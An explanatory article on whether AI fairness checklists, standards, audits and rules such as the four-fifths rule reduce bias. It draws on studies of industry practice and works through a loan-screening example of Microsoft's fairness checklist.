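# Fairness checklists, standards and audits in AI development: whether they reduce bias in deployed systems

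## What fairness guidelines are and how they are supposed to work

Fairness guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are written rules, recommendations and procedures meant to stop AI systems from treating some groups of people worse than others. Companies, governments, standards bodies and researchers have written them for systems that screen job applicants, price loans, recognise faces, pick patients for extra care or decide who sees an advertisement. They range from one-page statements of values to laws that carry fines. Nearly all are based on the expectation that a team required to look for unfair effects will find some and fix them.

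The harm is usually a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in a system's errors, decisions or benefits. A disparity can exist even if nobody intended or reported it.

### How an AI system can disadvantage a group

Most of these systems learn from past examples, so they inherit any biases or gaps in those examples. A résumé screener trained on a firm's past engineers, nearly all men, might mark down an applicant for having captained a women's football team. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that designers build hiring tools on data that does not sufficiently reflect all workers, and that the tools can then shut out qualified people by race, sex, ethnicity or disability. Burrows is a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination.

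A system can be biased even when its data is complete and accurate, because bias can also come from the choice of target variable, the quantity the system learns to predict. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model to predict next year's medical spending, since spending is easy to look up. If one group gets less treatment for the same illness, perhaps because its members live further from a clinic, their medical spending is lower, and the model ranks them as healthier than they are.

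A system's owner also has to set a threshold, the score at which a prediction turns into a decision. If a model gives most people in one group scores between 70 and 75 and most people in another scores between 65 and 70, nearly everyone passes at a threshold of 60. If the owner raises the threshold to 70 without changing the model, most of the first group still passes but few of the second do.

A tool's fairness also depends on how people use it. An employer might buy a typing test to screen out applicants who cannot type, and later start ranking everyone by speed and interviewing only the top ten. Small differences in speed that have little to do with the job then decide who gets an interview, and if those differences track group membership, applicants from slower groups are less likely to get one. US regulators recognised this in 1978, long before AI hiring tools. Under their Uniform Guidelines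 on Employee Selection Procedures, which EEOC (2024) regulations still contained, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by it.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Principles, the short statements of values that an organisation publishes about how it intends to build and use AI, have the least force. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 84 sets of principles, which had largely converged on a few ideas such as fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Ideas this abstract are easy to agree on. Two teams could both claim to have kept a promise to treat people fairly, even if one equalised approval rates and the other equalised error rates.

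A fairness checklist is a more specific list of questions or actions for finding and reducing unfair effects at particular stages of development. For example, a team collecting data checks who is missing from it, and a team about to launch checks results by group. Most of the AI ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues reviewed consisted of yes-or-no items. They think this format makes complicated decisions look like a simple matter of compliance. Teams don't have to follow a checklist unless a manager makes it a condition of launch.

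Documentation accompanies a dataset or a model and gives other people a record they can inspect. It describes where the data came from and the uses the makers intended. Good documentation also reports a disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group instead of only on average. An average can hide large differences between groups. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time overall may be right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77% of the time for the rest.

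Standards cover the whole organisation rather than one model. A standards body sets out how a company should manage risk, including who is responsible, what to record and how often to review the risks. Compliance is usually voluntary, though a customer can require it by contract, and outside bodies certify compliance with some standards. An impact assessment is a written analysis, normally done before launch, of whom a system could harm and what its owner will do about that. It has more force when a government requires it before the system can be used.

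In a bias audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines its results by group. New York City requires a yearly audit of certain automated hiring tools, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the results do not have to meet any particular threshold.

When any of these instruments is compulsory, it is a process requirement, which means an organisation must carry out steps such as assessing, documenting or auditing but need not achieve a set result. An outcome requirement, the strictest instrument, obliges the organisation to keep a measured disparity within a stated limit by whatever means it prefers. The difficulty then lies in choosing the groups, the measure and the limit in advance, because an organisation can comply fully even if they are chosen badly.

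Researchers have doubts about both abstract principles and existing regulation. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of fairness programmes in lending, cites many earlier works suggesting that abstract principles and best practices may not often lead to more responsible systems. Many empirical studies point to regulation as the way to motivate fairness work, but the same literature often describes existing rules on fairness testing as incomplete, hard to apply or poorly matched to practitioners' daily work.

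### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The best-known number in this field comes from US employment regulation, and it takes two divisions to compute. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Gerchick and colleagues give an example with 100 men and 100 women. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is

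0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

When one applicant can change the result, the threshold is crude, and the EEOC text allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, but chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. If a tool advances five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but advancing two more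 women would close the gap. Even in the example with 100 men and 100 women, an unbiased process would produce a gap of ten or more about one time in six.

The text also makes an exception for unusual applicant pools. Suppose the employer in the example runs a recruiting drive that brings in 100 more women, and the tool advances 60 of the 200. That is 20 more women than before, but their selection rate has dropped to 0.3 and their impact ratio to 0.6.

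Falling below four-fifths is not in itself a violation. Gerchick and colleagues quote the EEOC's description of the rule as "merely a rule of thumb". Under the guidelines, an employer must justify a procedure that has adverse impact, usually with a validity study, which provides evidence that the test relates to job performance. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The federal agencies first look at the "bottom line", meaning the result of the hiring process as a whole. If that shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the individual stages, so an AI screener that has adverse impact can go unexamined when a later interview stage offsets it.

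The rule's official standing was in doubt by late 2026. In June the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion would also make lawsuits harder by requiring a plaintiff to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and to point to an available alternative that works equally well and causes less disparity. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the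 White House for review. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act remains law and still prohibits unjustified adverse impact, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

### Why no list can settle which measure to use

The impact ratio compares selection rates. A team could just as well compare error rates, and the same tool can pass one comparison and fail the other. Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 loan applicants each, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The lender's tool treats the groups equally on two measures. In each group, it approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves do repay.

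In group A the tool approves 60 people, of whom 48 repay and 12 default. In group B it approves 40, of whom 32 repay and 8 default. Among people who would default, 12 of 40 (30%) get a loan in group A, compared with 8 of 60 (13%) in group B, so they are more than twice as likely to get one in group A. Group B's impact ratio is 0.67, well under four-fifths. Nobody can equalise these last two figures while keeping the first two as they are. Even a perfect tool, which would make no errors, would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B.

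The right fairness measure for a lender depends on what it owes applicants and on why the groups differ. Madaio and colleagues call fairness "essentially contested" for reasons like these, and doubt that there is an agreed set of technical steps to put in a checklist. They also cite interviews in which developers of chatbots and search engines felt that fairness in their products could not be expressed as a performance gap between groups. A checklist can make a team choose a measure and write down its reasons, but it can't ensure that the choice is correct.

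### The chain from guideline to outcome

For a guideline to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order. An organisation has to adopt it. The team has to use it on the system early enough for the answers to affect decisions. Using it has to reveal the problem. Someone with the authority to change the system has to correct the problem. The correction then has to last after deployment, through software updates, new kinds of users and customers who change the decision threshold.

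Each link can fail for ordinary reasons. Madaio and colleagues recount that a series of airline crashes in the 1980s prompted a research programme on the misuse of checklists in aviation. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items when they felt that other checks already covered them, and so missed critical actions. These airlines had adopted checklists, so the failure was at the second link. The third link can fail when a company lacks data. If it does not know its applicants' race or sex, it cannot calculate selection rates by group, however conscientious its team is.

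The invented numbers below show how modest losses at each link add up. They start with 1,000 deployed systems, each with a real disparity, and an assumed 70% of the remaining systems make it through each link.

| Link | What has to happen | Systems left, of 1,000 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The organisation takes on the guideline | 700 |
| Use | The team applies it to this system | 490 |
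| Detection | The work reveals the disparity | 343 |
| Correction | Someone changes the system | 240 |
| Persistence | The change lasts in deployment | 168 |

With a 70% success rate at every step, teams correct a disparity in only 168 of the 1,000 systems, or about one in six. If all the disparities start out equal and each correction removes half, the average disparity across all 1,000 falls by about 8%. A law that makes adoption universal, and changes nothing else, raises the number of corrected systems to 240. A single weak step makes a larger difference. If teams correct only a tenth of the problems they find, and the other steps still succeed 70% of the time, the number falls to 24.

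The chain leaves out some effects. A company may drop a risky product because it expects an audit, and no audit report will record that benefit. A guideline can also do harm if a completed form reassures people who would otherwise have kept looking for problems.

### Evidence of compliance and evidence of outcomes

Completed checklists, certificates and published audits are evidence about the adoption and use of fairness guidelines. They make up much of what organisations report because they are easy to count. But an organisation can produce them through symbolic compliance, adopting the visible form of a rule without altering the decisions the rule was meant to change. A change in developers' decisions, such as a postponed launch or a different target variable, is better evidence because it shows that the work reached the correction stage.

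Showing that a guideline changed outcomes requires measuring the same disparity in the deployed system before and after the guideline took effect. It also requires some estimate of what would have happened without the guideline, based on similar systems it did not cover or on a well-timed change in the rules. Without that comparison, a narrowing gap may only reflect a different pool of applicants. Companies that volunteer for a guideline are especially hard to evaluate because they may be the ones that would have fixed their systems anyway. Counts of bias incidents, the cases in which someone notices and records a deployed system treating a group worse, cannot replace measurement because they rise when more people are looking as well as when more people are harmed.

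## How companies handle fairness without set procedures

Knowing what companies do without a guideline helps show whether adopting one changes anything. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe ad hoc fairness work, with no set procedure, owner or budget. Usually one employee started it out of conviction, or a team started it after a complaint.

### Who notices a problem

Customers or journalists were often the first to notice fairness problems. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. An engineer working on image classification said that you release the model and learn about fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only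 after deployment, despite running user studies. Interviewees said their teams looked for security risks before anyone complained, but seldom did the same for unfairness.

Employees found other problems by looking for them. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 26 people at 19 organisations described their work on "responsible AI", the industry's umbrella term for fairness, transparency, accountability and similar aims. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for launch. One employee shared screenshots of bad outputs to build support.

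What a team notices also depends on who is in it. One developer in the Holstein study worked on an image-captioning product that recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. Customers complained, and the obvious remedy was to add more pictures. The developer could have checked pictures of Beyoncé, but nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like, so they couldn't check the new pictures.

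### How teams test

Early testing was often a brainstorm in which team members listed everything they could think of that might offend someone and tried it on the system. Holstein and colleagues put their survey questions about fairness measurement to only about 69 respondents. Of those, roughly 16 said their team had fairness metrics and 14 said it ran automated fairness tests.

A disaggregated evaluation is more systematic, but it requires a team to choose a measure, choose the groups and find data that records who belongs to which group. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Madaio had also led the 2020 checklist study. The researchers interviewed a manager on each team and led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops on designing an evaluation of their own product.

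Teams found it hard to choose a fairness measure because their usual measures tracked something else. A text-prediction team normally counted how often users accepted a suggestion, but one of its managers pointed out that usage is not the same as success, since a gap in acceptance between groups would not necessarily reveal any harm. A fraud-detection team had to choose between the government's fraud auditors, who wanted a strict model, and the money-transfer companies that bought the product, which wanted a model that flagged fewer clients. The team let the companies decide. People whose transactions the system might wrongly flag took no part in the discussion, although a fairness measure would presumably need to consider them first.

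The other obstacle was a lack of demographic data, because privacy rules kept teams from collecting the details they needed. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues to volunteer theirs, but one participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". A team in the Holstein study that worked on automated hiring built a tool to infer applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The tool was buggy, and the team decided against using it.

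The researchers encouraged each team to continue the design work during the two to six weeks between its workshops. Some teams had other fairness work under way, but none had discussed the workshop topics again. Even people interested enough to volunteer for the study did not continue the evaluation when nobody had scheduled it.

### Who can delay a launch

Several of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that co-workers listened to their concerns because of their rank. A data scientist who volunteered with the responsible-AI team saw ethical problems but could not get them across, and said that more senior people made the decisions. At a workshop the researchers later ran at a machine-learning conference, several groups describing an ideal company recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, have a veto that nobody could overrule.

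Fairness advocates without a veto had to persuade their colleagues, usually with arguments about money. Employers most often measured the interviewees' work by revenue, so some argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In the Holstein survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said none at all. A product manager in the 2022 workshops described pressure to ship to every language and region at once, and tension over anything that slowed the release.

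Some practitioners at companies without a set fairness procedure added fairness to a process that was already mandatory. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) called this "piggybacking" in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, a study of 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One data scientist had written a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. But every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching an AI feature, so the data scientist made allies on the privacy team and added fairness questions to its form. Nobody had to be persuaded to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness too.

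The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement would last, and wanted leaders to put resources into fairness itself. Presumably a team could also answer the new questions badly and ship anyway. A product manager used another tactic with a similar weakness, scoring models from 1 to 10 and giving low marks to any that lacked a fairness analysis, because engineers dislike low scores. Other participants who used numbers this way admitted that the numbers left out much of what fairness meant for the people affected.

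### When the advocate leaves

Much of the work on fairness depended on individual employees' contacts and spare time. Most companies in the 2023 study left fairness out of annual staff evaluations, and explaining it to colleagues fell to a few motivated people. One engineer, a woman of colour, felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone else on why fairness should come first. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress, and some left their organisations within about a year of the interview.

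There is little evidence on what happened next, so the consequences are partly guesswork. Written material can last. The same engineer, at a small start-up, wrote a crash course on fairness in her spare time, and the company made it part of the standard training for new staff. Informal arrangements are more likely to end when the person who made them leaves. If only one employee knows which groups to check and whom to call about a bad result, the next version of the model may go out unchecked, which would be a failure at the last link of the chain, where a correction has to persist.

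### What changed after 2023

Newer studies describe a more organised approach. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of practitioners in companies. The review covered privacy, explainability and safety as well as fairness. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only studies whose researchers had engaged directly with industry practitioners, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. The earliest study dates from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025. Two of the reviewers annotated every paper, and the whole team helped group the findings into themes.

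In the early papers, many participants had never tested for fairness. The others sometimes found bias by chance, or started an assessment after a casual conversation at work. From 2023 on, researchers increasingly met people whose jobs were dedicated to responsible AI, including engineers, designers and policy analysts. Smith and colleagues found fairness specialists who had built their own testing pipelines. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially when their employers helped them learn the software. Companies also turned voluntary principles into compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some made good documentation part of employees' performance targets.

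Testing also seems to have moved earlier. In several studies from 2024 and 2025, teams looked for bias while still defining the problem. In the hospital example from the previous section, someone could object at that stage to predicting spending instead of sickness.

The most useful comparison in the review comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. A change of sample cannot explain this result, but it reflects the practitioners' impressions and does not show a change in any product.

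Deng and colleagues cite three less encouraging studies, all from 2022 or earlier, of regulated fields such as finance, human resources and healthcare. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal commitment, but they rarely gave systematic support or assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, and the testing stayed improvised. A bank might add a fairness line to its model-approval form, and a developer with no training might enter whatever figure the software printed. The bank would formally have adopted and used a guideline, but it would have little chance of detecting a disparity. The studies show that ad hoc practice can coexist with a legal duty, though they are too few and too old to show how common this is now.

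### The barriers that remain

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack training. Some draw the wrong conclusions from good tools. Balayn and colleagues watched practitioners run every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then pick some to justify the model. Because fairness metrics can conflict, anyone who runs enough of them will probably find one that makes their model look fair. In an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring data on people's sex. Without that data, a résumé screener can still mark down an applicant who captained a women's football team, and its owner will find the effect harder to measure.

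Incentives are an equally common complaint, also raised in more than 120 papers. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff and work to deadlines that product teams set. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues in 2024 and by Smith and colleagues in 2025 said they had time only for surface-level checks. The Smith study supports both halves of the review, since specialists can have a proper testing pipeline but too little time to use it well.

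Companies spend more on fairness work when outsiders demand it. Practitioners told researchers that leaders paid more attention once customers asked for something specific, or once a law was in force or on its way. Appeals to long-term profit also worked, but according to several studies, they risk encouraging companies to adopt fairness tools for publicity.

More than 100 papers say that the available tools and guidelines do not fit particular products. Most fairness software compares a model's predictions across groups, which suits a loan model, but a chatbot team needs to judge whole conversations, including their tone. A recommender system changes over time, because what it shows people affects what they click on, and their clicks become its next training data. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe in 2024 and found that their organisations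 struggled to apply guidelines from the big technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to stages of development. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something built for a specific product, field or stage.

### How far to trust the account of progress

The claim that practice has improved is based mainly on what practitioners said. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show that a company uses a procedure, but they can't show that a disparity shrank.

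The samples are also narrow. Deng and colleagues say in one passage that about 80% of the papers include participants from the United States, and in another that 38% recruited there. These figures are hard to reconcile, but under either one the United States is the most common location, followed by Europe. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

If companies with poor practice are the least willing to take part in research, all of these studies make the industry look better than it is. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had attracted bad press, and warned that their volunteers may have been unusually motivated. Many of the people they contacted declined, often because they feared leaks. For the 2023 study, a second call for workshop participants drew 42 responses and produced six participants.

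That bias alone would not create a false trend, because it affects old and new studies alike, but a change in whom researchers recruit could. In 2019 there were few fairness specialists to interview, so researchers talked to ordinary product teams. By 2025 they could interview specialists, who describe set procedures. The literature would then show progress even if the typical product team worked much as before. The arrival of these specialists is itself some progress, but it is weaker evidence about the many teams that have none.

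Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, three co-wrote the Holstein study, and all nine have published papers of the type they reviewed. They are therefore well informed, and they are frank about the problems that remain, but an outsider might have distinguished less sharply between the two periods.

Two later studies, both from December 2025, suggest caution. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries, a much wider spread than usual. Participants knew about fairness and could name several sources of bias, but their practices were inconsistent, with gaps in documentation, and model performance, deadlines and missing features often took priority over fairness. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a dissertation by Malone-Gawu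 (2025), nine practitioners called their companies' fairness initiatives fragmented and unevenly applied, and said that good intentions faded as projects went on. That sample is too small to settle much, but the complaints closely match those from 2019.

Many large companies probably now have dedicated roles and routine tests, but the evidence that the average team has them is much weaker.

### Small firms and bought-in models

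Start-ups appear to be further behind. According to the 2026 review, they have more trouble finding support for this work than large technology companies do. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small businesses saw the point of checking models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little time for it. That study predates the boom in generative AI, which has made it far easier for a small firm to launch an AI product without training a model. There is little recent evidence on how such firms check for bias.

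When a firm of any size builds a product on another company's language model, neither company has everything needed to test the product for fairness. The firm may hold data about the product's users, whom the developer may never see, but it knows little about how the developer trained the model. Suppose an insurer's chatbot gives vaguer answers to customers who write in a regional dialect. The insurer could discover this from its own logs, but it cannot retrain the model, so it would probably have to rewrite its instructions to the model or ask the supplier for a fix.

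Harms from language models are also harder to measure. Many are representational, meaning that the system stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group, and selection rates don't capture that. Researchers have published tests for such harms. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated these systems for their jobs, and they often could not use the public tests, although they wanted to. The likely alternatives are to skip the measurement or to write a private test that outsiders may not understand. Deng and colleagues say that generative AI remains substantially understudied, so the progress they report comes mostly from older kinds of system.

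### How secure the new roles are

A dedicated job is supposed to keep fairness work going after any one enthusiast leaves, but companies can move or abolish the job. The 2026 review describes design, policy and user-facing roles in responsible AI as often fragile. News from that summer also suggests this, though little of it concerns fairness directly. Ramesh (2026) reported in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* that OpenAI's head of ethics left after less than a year. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks rather than bias. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company disputes this and says the team remains.

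Google planned to move a roughly 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move brought the team closer to the company's lobbying and public-policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. Nobody has shown that this happened, and a team of 90 is very different from the lone volunteers of 2019. But reviewers outside the laboratory may hear about a new model later, when its launch is harder to delay.

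## What a fairness checklist contains and how teams use it

A checklist looks like a good remedy for fairness work that depends on one enthusiast, because it can stay in use after that person leaves. Microsoft has published a detailed one, *AI Fairness Checklist*, which Madaio and colleagues developed in a 2020 study. It covers six stages of a product's life: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. For each stage, the researchers suggest meetings where a team could go through the items, such as a design review or the go/no-go discussion before a launch.

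The checklist's preamble states that nobody can guarantee fairness or fully "debias" a system. The checklist sets no threshold that a product has to meet, and teams are expected to add, reword and remove items.

### A loan model at each stage

Suppose a bank wants a model to screen personal loan applications. Loan officers now read every application, and the model would decide most of them without a person involved.

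At the envision stage, the team describes the system's purpose, the people it will affect and the harm it might do to each group. It also considers "whether the system should exist" and whether it needs AI at all. Possible harms include unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some people, and stereotyping. For a lender, the main harm is unfair allocation. The groups need not be ones that discrimination law protects, and the lender's team thinks of recent immigrants, who may have good incomes but only a short credit history in the country. The team is supposed to consult some of them and find out whether they would rather the system did not exist. If the team cannot remove a potential harm, it records why and considers "aborting development", which is also an option at later stages.

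At the define stage, the team specifies the model, the data and the fairness criteria, including how far the system may deviate from them. The bank's team decides that among people who repay, approval rates for recent immigrants and for everyone else should be within five percentage points of each other. Writing this down early helps, because a team that already has a result may choose a limit that the result meets. When the team examines the data, it finds that the bank has repayment records only for people its officers approved, so nobody knows how many of the rejected immigrants would have repaid.

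The team then builds a prototype and tests it on past borrowers. Of those who repaid, the model approves 85% of the long-term residents but only 73% of the recent immigrants. The team adds records of rent payments, and the difference shrinks from 12 points to 4. The prototype now passes. The next item is user testing, because a system that meets its criteria can still do harm they do not cover. In a trial, several immigrants abandon the online form because it does not accept their foreign payslips. They never receive a score, so the approval rates do not include them.

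At the build stage, the team runs the same tests again on the production version to catch problems introduced after the first round. For example, if the bank has since dropped rent records because they cost too much, the gap is back to 12 points, and only the repeated test would reveal it. The team should then revise the system or, if it cannot, document why and consider stopping. Because the checklist only requires the team to consider stopping, a team that documents a 12-point gap and carries on has still completed the item.

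Some launch items fit a bank badly. Madaio and colleagues want teams to take part in public benchmarks, shared tests that let outsiders compare products, but a bank is unlikely to find one for its loans or to publish its customers' records. Other items are more useful, such as setting up a way for rejected applicants to complain and a process for deciding when to shut the model down. The shutdown process only works if the bank keeps enough loan officers to take over. The team also needs a way to decide whether to allow new uses, such as another department using the scores to set interest rates.

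The last stage, evolve, lasts as long as the product is in use. The team monitors its fairness criteria, complaints and changes in who applies. If a new factory recruits several thousand workers from abroad, the earlier test results may no longer hold. The bank will not know for months or years whether the new applicants repay, so it has to watch approval rates until it can recalculate its fairness criterion.

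### What practitioners wanted and feared

Madaio and colleagues developed their fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They began with 14 interviews, in which they showed people a surgical checklist but not a fairness checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and other colleagues drafted a first version. In eight workshops, 19 participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on those that would be easy or difficult. The researchers revised the list and repeated the exercise with 21 participants in another 19 workshops. This time they also showed storyboards (short drawn scenes) of a team using the list well or badly, and participants drew their own.

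Most participants liked the idea of a checklist. Many were anxious about missing harms they did not know to look for. Others wanted protection from colleagues' irritation when they raised concerns. One participant felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel" because the company had no set checkpoint for raising them. Several compared a checklist to the "big red button" in software security, and one wanted everyone to be able to press such a button without being labelled a troublemaker. A formal list would also give teams an official reason to spend time on fairness. When a team is overloaded, one participant said, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes".

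Consulting the people a system would affect and monitoring fairness after launch looked especially hard. Most participants doubted that their teams had the resources for consultation, and those who had done it were unsure how much weight to give the answers, since paying customers usually have more influence. Teams already tracked adoption, revenue and speed in their live products, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it before launch. At the bank, such a team would probably miss the effect of the new factory. The researchers kept both kinds of item in the checklist, partly because they hoped to push companies to change.

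Participants mainly feared that a checklist would suggest a team could guarantee fairness by following steps. One recalled people completing security checklists and wrongly assuming their products were secure. Another warned that any item based on a numerical target would be easy to game. Yet participants also wanted companies to include fairness in the metrics they use to judge managers. One imagined a quarterly report to a vice-president that rated each product manager green, yellow or red. This conflicts with the concern about gaming, because managers can game a colour rating as easily as a numerical target.

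Participants thought a checklist would need support from senior management. Their companies had faced the same problem with accessibility, the effort to make software usable by people with disabilities. Teams had at first shipped products despite accessibility problems, but by the time of the study, one participant said, they would "definitely block shipping". Another recalled that it took years to get engineers to write code that others could translate into foreign languages. Participants from start-ups lacked even a formal development process to attach a checklist to.

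The researchers concluded that a checklist could turn ad hoc fairness work into a routine, but only if it fits the way a team already works and the company's culture supports it. They did not measure whether the checklist changes any system, and when they published, they had not yet run their planned pilot studies with teams. Their evidence is what practitioners expected, and the workshop participants may have judged the checklist more favorably because its designers were present.

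### The work of adapting a list

The advice to customise the list did not specify who would do this or how. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants edited the Microsoft list for their own product while thinking aloud, then drew a storyboard of how their team had used or would use it. Only three had used the list before, so much of the evidence again describes how participants expected to use it.

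Adapting the checklist to a particular team turned out to be a large job. A team that handles American medical records has to add the requirements of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. A team that builds on another company's model starts after the supplier has made most of the choices in the define stage. Someone also has to decide which stages the team can skip and whether to regroup the items by theme. Most participants expected a product manager to adapt the checklist, because product managers already dealt with compliance, but the manager would need data scientists to say which items applied.

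Then someone has to turn each item into a task with a person responsible and a deadline. One participant loved the item about whom the system gives power to and takes power from, but predicted that whoever received it would ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" At the bank, a manager might respond by setting up a phone number that rejected applicants can call to reach a loan officer, though colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

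The software that teams already use to plan and release products created extra work. Teams wanted the checklist built into it, but some companies' in-house programs are hard to add to. Such software also tends to suit one-time tasks, whereas the bank's team has to repeat its tests with every version.

The researchers call all this "articulation work", an established term for the planning, persuading and coordinating that make other work possible. They found that colleagues and employers undervalue it. For example, a data scientist probably won't get credit for a week of meetings about which items to keep, as they would for a more accurate model.

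The meetings may still be useful. Several participants thought that arguing over the items would teach their colleagues what to look for and give engineers, managers and reviewers a common vocabulary. One said that such a template matters less after a team has filled it in a few times, because its members are by then aware of the issues.

Participants were unsure who should be responsible for the checklist. One called the job of creating the template "a gray zone". Another did not know who could stop a project after a bad fairness test, and wanted a trained adviser to review each completed list. A manager at a data-science consultancy worried instead that a compliance officer who demanded the list for every project would turn it into "busywork".

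Customising a checklist can also remove important items. Madaio and colleagues cite an example from Pushkarna and colleagues, in which a team adapted a documentation template for one dataset and then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted template lacked sections that proved highly relevant to the second dataset. The same could happen with a fairness checklist, especially if a busy team drops the items it finds hardest.

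### Yes-or-no questions and prompts for discussion

Many other checklists are shorter and consist of yes-or-no questions. A programmer can add Deon, a checklist from the data-science company DrivenData, to a project's files with one command. One of its questions is whether the team has tested the model's results for fairness across the groups it affects. The European Union's expert group on AI published ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in 2020 as a voluntary self-assessment. It covers seven requirements, one of which is diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Many of its questions begin with "Did you", including one about whether the organisation has established procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

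A team can easily give a true but useless answer to such questions. The bank could answer yes to Deon's question after comparing men with women, without looking at immigrants. It could answer yes to ALTAI's because it has written procedures, even if no one follows them. Madaio and colleagues tried to avoid this by using verbs such as "scrutinize" and leaving teams to define their own criteria. They wanted their checklist items to start conversations that would not otherwise happen.

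Outsiders can hardly check how a team has used a discussion prompt. If a team says it has tested its model by group, an auditor can ask for the results, but the evidence that it has scrutinised its vision for potential harms may be a ten-minute meeting. A sensible checklist would probably use plain questions for steps that have a clear answer, such as whether anyone re-tested the production version, and open prompts for choices such as which groups to compare.

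How a team uses a checklist may matter more than its format. Only one of the 13 participants in the customisation study, the consultancy manager, had used Deon. The manager's team discussed its ethics checklist during a project's half-day opening meeting or in a separate meeting. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could refer back to that discussion and explain that it needed those data to measure the disparity. A yes-or-no list can therefore lead to the kind of discussion that the format is thought to discourage, though this is one favourable account from a willing user. The manager also said that a checklist helps people who engage "in good faith", but did not know how to make a company do so.

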